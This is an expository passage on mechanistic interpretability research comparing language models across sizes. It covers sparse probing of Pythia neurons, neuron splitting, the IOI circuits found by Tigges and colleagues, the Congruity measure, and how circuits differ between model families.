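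## Individual neurons and circuits across sizes

If a small model's representation is a coarser version of a large model's, a single unit for French text in the small model might correspond to several in the large one, such as units for French verbs and French names. CKA depends too much on broad distinctions to show this, but researchers can test it by choosing one concept and looking for the units that respond to it in each model in a family.

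These units are often neurons, which are the individual entries in the internal vector of a layer's MLP after the MLP has applied its nonlinear function. The function acts on each entry separately, so a single neuron is more likely to have its own meaning than a single entry of the hidden state. The model's design also fixes the number of neurons, so they can't split when a researcher chooses a larger dictionary.

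### Sparse probing in seven Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 concepts in the v0 Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. The concepts came from ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words such as "social security", plain-text properties such as capital letters, and facts about people such as their occupation.

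They used sparse probes, classifiers that can draw on at most $k$ neurons from one layer:

$$\hat z=\mathrm{sign}(w^\top a+b),\qquad \lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

Here $a$ holds the layer's neuron activations, $\hat z$ is the probe's prediction of whether the concept is present, and $\lVert w\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero weights. They first kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the concept. They then repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, reducing $k$ from 256 to 1. A model represents a concept sparsely if a probe with very few neurons does nearly as well as one with many.

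The score for each probe on held-out text was $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of the concept's occurrences that it detects. On average, larger models represented concepts more sparsely, but the trend varied between groups.

| Change as models grow | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Fewer neurons needed | Programming languages, facts about people |
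| A single matching neuron appears only in larger models | Facts about people, some types of context |
| Little change | Parts of speech, compound words |
| More neurons needed | Some of the simplest plain-text properties |

Gurnee and colleagues explain the first three rows with the quantization model, under which even small models would learn common concepts such as parts of speech. They explain the last row by neuron splitting, where a small model might have one neuron for all words in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

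An invented example shows why splitting makes a concept look less sparse. Suppose abbreviations make up 60% of words in capitals, constants 30% and shouting 10%. In the small model, the one general neuron has an $F_1$ of 1. In the large model, the best single neuron, for abbreviations, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.6, so its $F_1$ is 0.75. A probe needs all three neurons to reach an $F_1$ of 1.

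The capital-letters case illustrates what a larger model could do. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace this split from one model to another. Superposition would produce the same pattern of scores if the larger model spread the general concept over three neurons that also respond to unrelated things. Checking which neurons are active together can help distinguish these explanations, because after a split usually only one of the three neurons would respond to a given word, whereas in superposition all three would.

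The rise in sparsity may also be partly an artefact of searching more neurons. Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons and Pythia-6.9B has 524,288, so the search for the best match covers 43 times as many candidates in the larger model. Testing on held-out text guards against overfitting, but a larger pool is still more likely to contain a neuron that happens to track the concept. The random baseline doesn't correct for this, because it uses random combinations of neurons without searching for the best ones. However, the larger pool can't explain the whole pattern, because parts of speech and compound words showed little change.

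### A French neuron at two sizes

Some neurons activate almost only on French text. Fixing one of these neurons at zero raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average in Pythia-70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. Across the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the loss on text outside the relevant context barely changed.

This fits the coarser-version account if the 6.9B model divides French among several more specific neurons. But the larger model could also have several neurons that do the same job, so that the others compensate when one is removed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the loss on each token. Removing a neuron for French verbs should increase the loss mostly at verbs, while removing one of several duplicates should increase it little on any token.

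There is some evidence of duplication in larger models. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) measured how well a model's components can replace one another, and the score rose from 0.162 in Qwen2.5 1.5B to 0.275 in the 14B model. The study covers a different model family and doesn't test the French neuron, but it weakens the case that the drop from 8% to 0.2% reflects splitting.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which the activation of a general neuron is predicted from the sum of a few specific ones. Across sizes, this would mean predicting the French neuron in the 70M model from a handful of neurons in the 6.9B model. If each of those neurons responded to a different part of French, the evidence for splitting would be much stronger.

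### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

Neurons can also be compared without choosing concepts in advance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta Neurons", which recur across different models. Their number $N_{\text{shared}}$ grows with the total number of neurons $N$ as

$$N_{\text{shared}}\propto N^{\beta},\qquad \beta<1$$

If $\beta$ were 0.8, for instance, a model with ten times as many neurons would have 6.3 times as many shared neurons, and the proportion of its neurons that are shared would be 37% lower. Larger models therefore have more neurons in common with other models, but these make up a smaller proportion of their total. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether a researcher cares about the number of shared neurons or their proportion.

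The paper's explanation is that more concepts have their own neuron in larger models, but the number of concepts stored in overlapping patterns specific to one network grows even faster. The share of matching neurons can therefore fall even if the same concepts recur, because two models could represent a rare concept through different combinations of neurons.

### The same algorithm with different heads

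A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. Its parts are usually attention heads and MLPs, along with the connections between them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in six Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B, on four tasks:

| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
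|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification (IOI) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | A number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

To find a circuit, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a corrupted input. For IOI, the corrupted input swaps the names so that the answer becomes John.

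Saying that two models have the "same circuit" can mean that they use matching components, such as a head at the same relative depth with the same attention pattern, or that they follow the same steps with different components. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that researchers have no settled criterion for when two circuits are the same.

Tigges and colleagues tested for the same steps, using the IOI algorithm that *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had found in GPT-2 small:

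1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy that name to the output.

In Pythia, copy-suppression heads also help at the last step by lowering the probability of the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small such heads reduce performance on this task.

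In five models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, they measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected types. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The only clear difference between sizes was that Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. This is good evidence that the main steps recur, but up to half of the effect at some steps came from heads they couldn't classify. The criterion for the first step was also lenient, because a head only needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score.

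Individual heads were much less stable than the steps, even within one model. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance held steady. Changing the random seed has a similar effect, as Trott found for previous-token heads. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Pythia-14M models with different seeds learned to distinguish word senses along very similar trajectories, but their key heads were in different layers.

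Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.60 for gendered pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.90 for greater-than. This may be partly because larger models have more components available. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLPs, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056, so a circuit could gain components while occupying a smaller fraction of the model.

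Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as more heads sharing each role rather than heads becoming more specialised. If they are right, the growth is evidence against the idea that finer units replace coarse ones. But they scored every head on the same broad role. Ten name movers that each handled a different kind of name would look like ten duplicates, so the tests can't rule out finer specialisation.

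### Comparing algorithms with Congruity

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Their measure, Congruity, compares models A and B as follows:

1. Make altered copies of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. For IOI, this means giving the heads outside the circuit the outputs they would have had with the names swapped.
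2. Check whether a copy of A has hidden states more similar to another copy of A than to a copy of B. Similarity here depends on how well linear maps predict each set of hidden states from the other. Then make the same check starting from B.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and count the checks, $s$, in which the copy of the same model was the closer one.

$$\mathrm{Congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

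If copies of the same model are always closer, $s=2n$ and Congruity is 0. If a copy's origin makes no difference, copies of the same model are closer in about half the checks, so $s\approx n$ and Congruity is close to 1.

The first test of congruity used small transformers with known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity can therefore distinguish between algorithms for the same task, and intermediate values can mean that the algorithms are different but related.

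Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on 200 IOI sentences, with ten altered copies of each model. Average Congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. It was higher for two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, though they suggest that the name-mover heads may be similar. These exceptions don't mean that the 160M and 410M models disagree with other Pythia sizes.

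Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough for IOI, because Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to it on that task. That seems too strong. The 160M model lacks duplicate-token heads that larger models use, so any equivalence holds only for a fairly coarse description of the algorithm.

High Congruity within a family may also come from shared training text and a shared tokenizer, which could make the Pythia models' hidden states similar whatever algorithm they use. A high score means only that another model is about as close to a model as that model's own altered copies are, so high scores are easier to reach when the alterations change the hidden states a lot. Sun and Toneva got a score of 0.48 even when they compared GPT-2's next-token prediction with its ability to label parts of speech. Comparing models trained on the same text but known to solve a task differently would show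 whether high Congruity reflects a shared algorithm or only a shared family.

### Tasks and concepts that suit small models

The four tasks in Tigges and colleagues' study are easy enough that every model above 70M ends training with about the same performance. This makes the models' circuits comparable, but using only easy tasks excludes the cases where size is most likely to matter. A task that only large models solve, such as the entity comparisons that OLMo-2 learns at 13B but not at 7B, has no small-model circuit to compare. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may show different trends.

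Comparing circuits across sizes is less informative when one of the models fails the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia sizes up to 1.4B. The four larger models were at least 92.9% accurate, but Pythia-70M was only 30 to 67% accurate and also differed from the others on several circuit measures. Those differences could come from its size or from its failure to do the task.

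Probing tests for concepts that researchers choose, which may differ from those a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that activates on most verbs but not on passive ones, and a neuron for ice hockey players that seems to respond to Canada. If a larger model's finer distinctions don't match any label in the probing data, the probe would show that no single neuron fits the label, but not which distinctions the model makes instead.

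The circuits researchers find also depend on their methods. The original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small retained 87% of the model's performance, but the post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* shows that such figures are highly sensitive to how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the overlap between circuits for different tasks changed with the method for ranking components. Comparing sizes therefore requires the same method throughout, and preferably several seeds at each size. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) comes close to this design by studying subject–verb agreement in ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one Pythia-1B model.

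### Circuits in larger models

More recent studies of models with up to 9 billion parameters suggest that family matters more than size. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models from 1.7B to 9B compare numbers. Qwen models of different sizes had a highly consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads write the relevant information. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that, on IOI, even the type of attention pattern that carries the answer can differ between models of about 1B parameters from different families.

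*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by disabling heads one at a time and counting how many removals it took to destroy 80% of a circuit's performance on IOI, repeated sequences and factual recall. It took 1 to 6 removals in Qwen2.5 models and 4 to 135 in Pythia models. On one factual-recall test, Pythia-1.4B needed 50 removals, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is nearly the same size, needed one.

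The paper attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, which makes several heads in Qwen2.5 share the same keys and values. But it compares only one family of each design, so the difference could also come from training data or other choices. A low count also may not mean that the circuit is small. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important IOI heads are all in the first layer, where damage could disrupt everything that follows.

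*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares three sizes within each of the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, so that differences between families aren't mistaken for effects of size. It learns a few directions in the hidden state, replaces their values with those from another input, and measures whether the output changes accordingly. The effect was not clearly weaker in the largest model of any family (6.9B, 7B and 8B, respectively) than in the middle-sized one. Concepts in larger models therefore don't seem too spread out for a few directions to control. The method learns new directions for each model, so the result doesn't show that the directions in a small model correspond to those in a large one.
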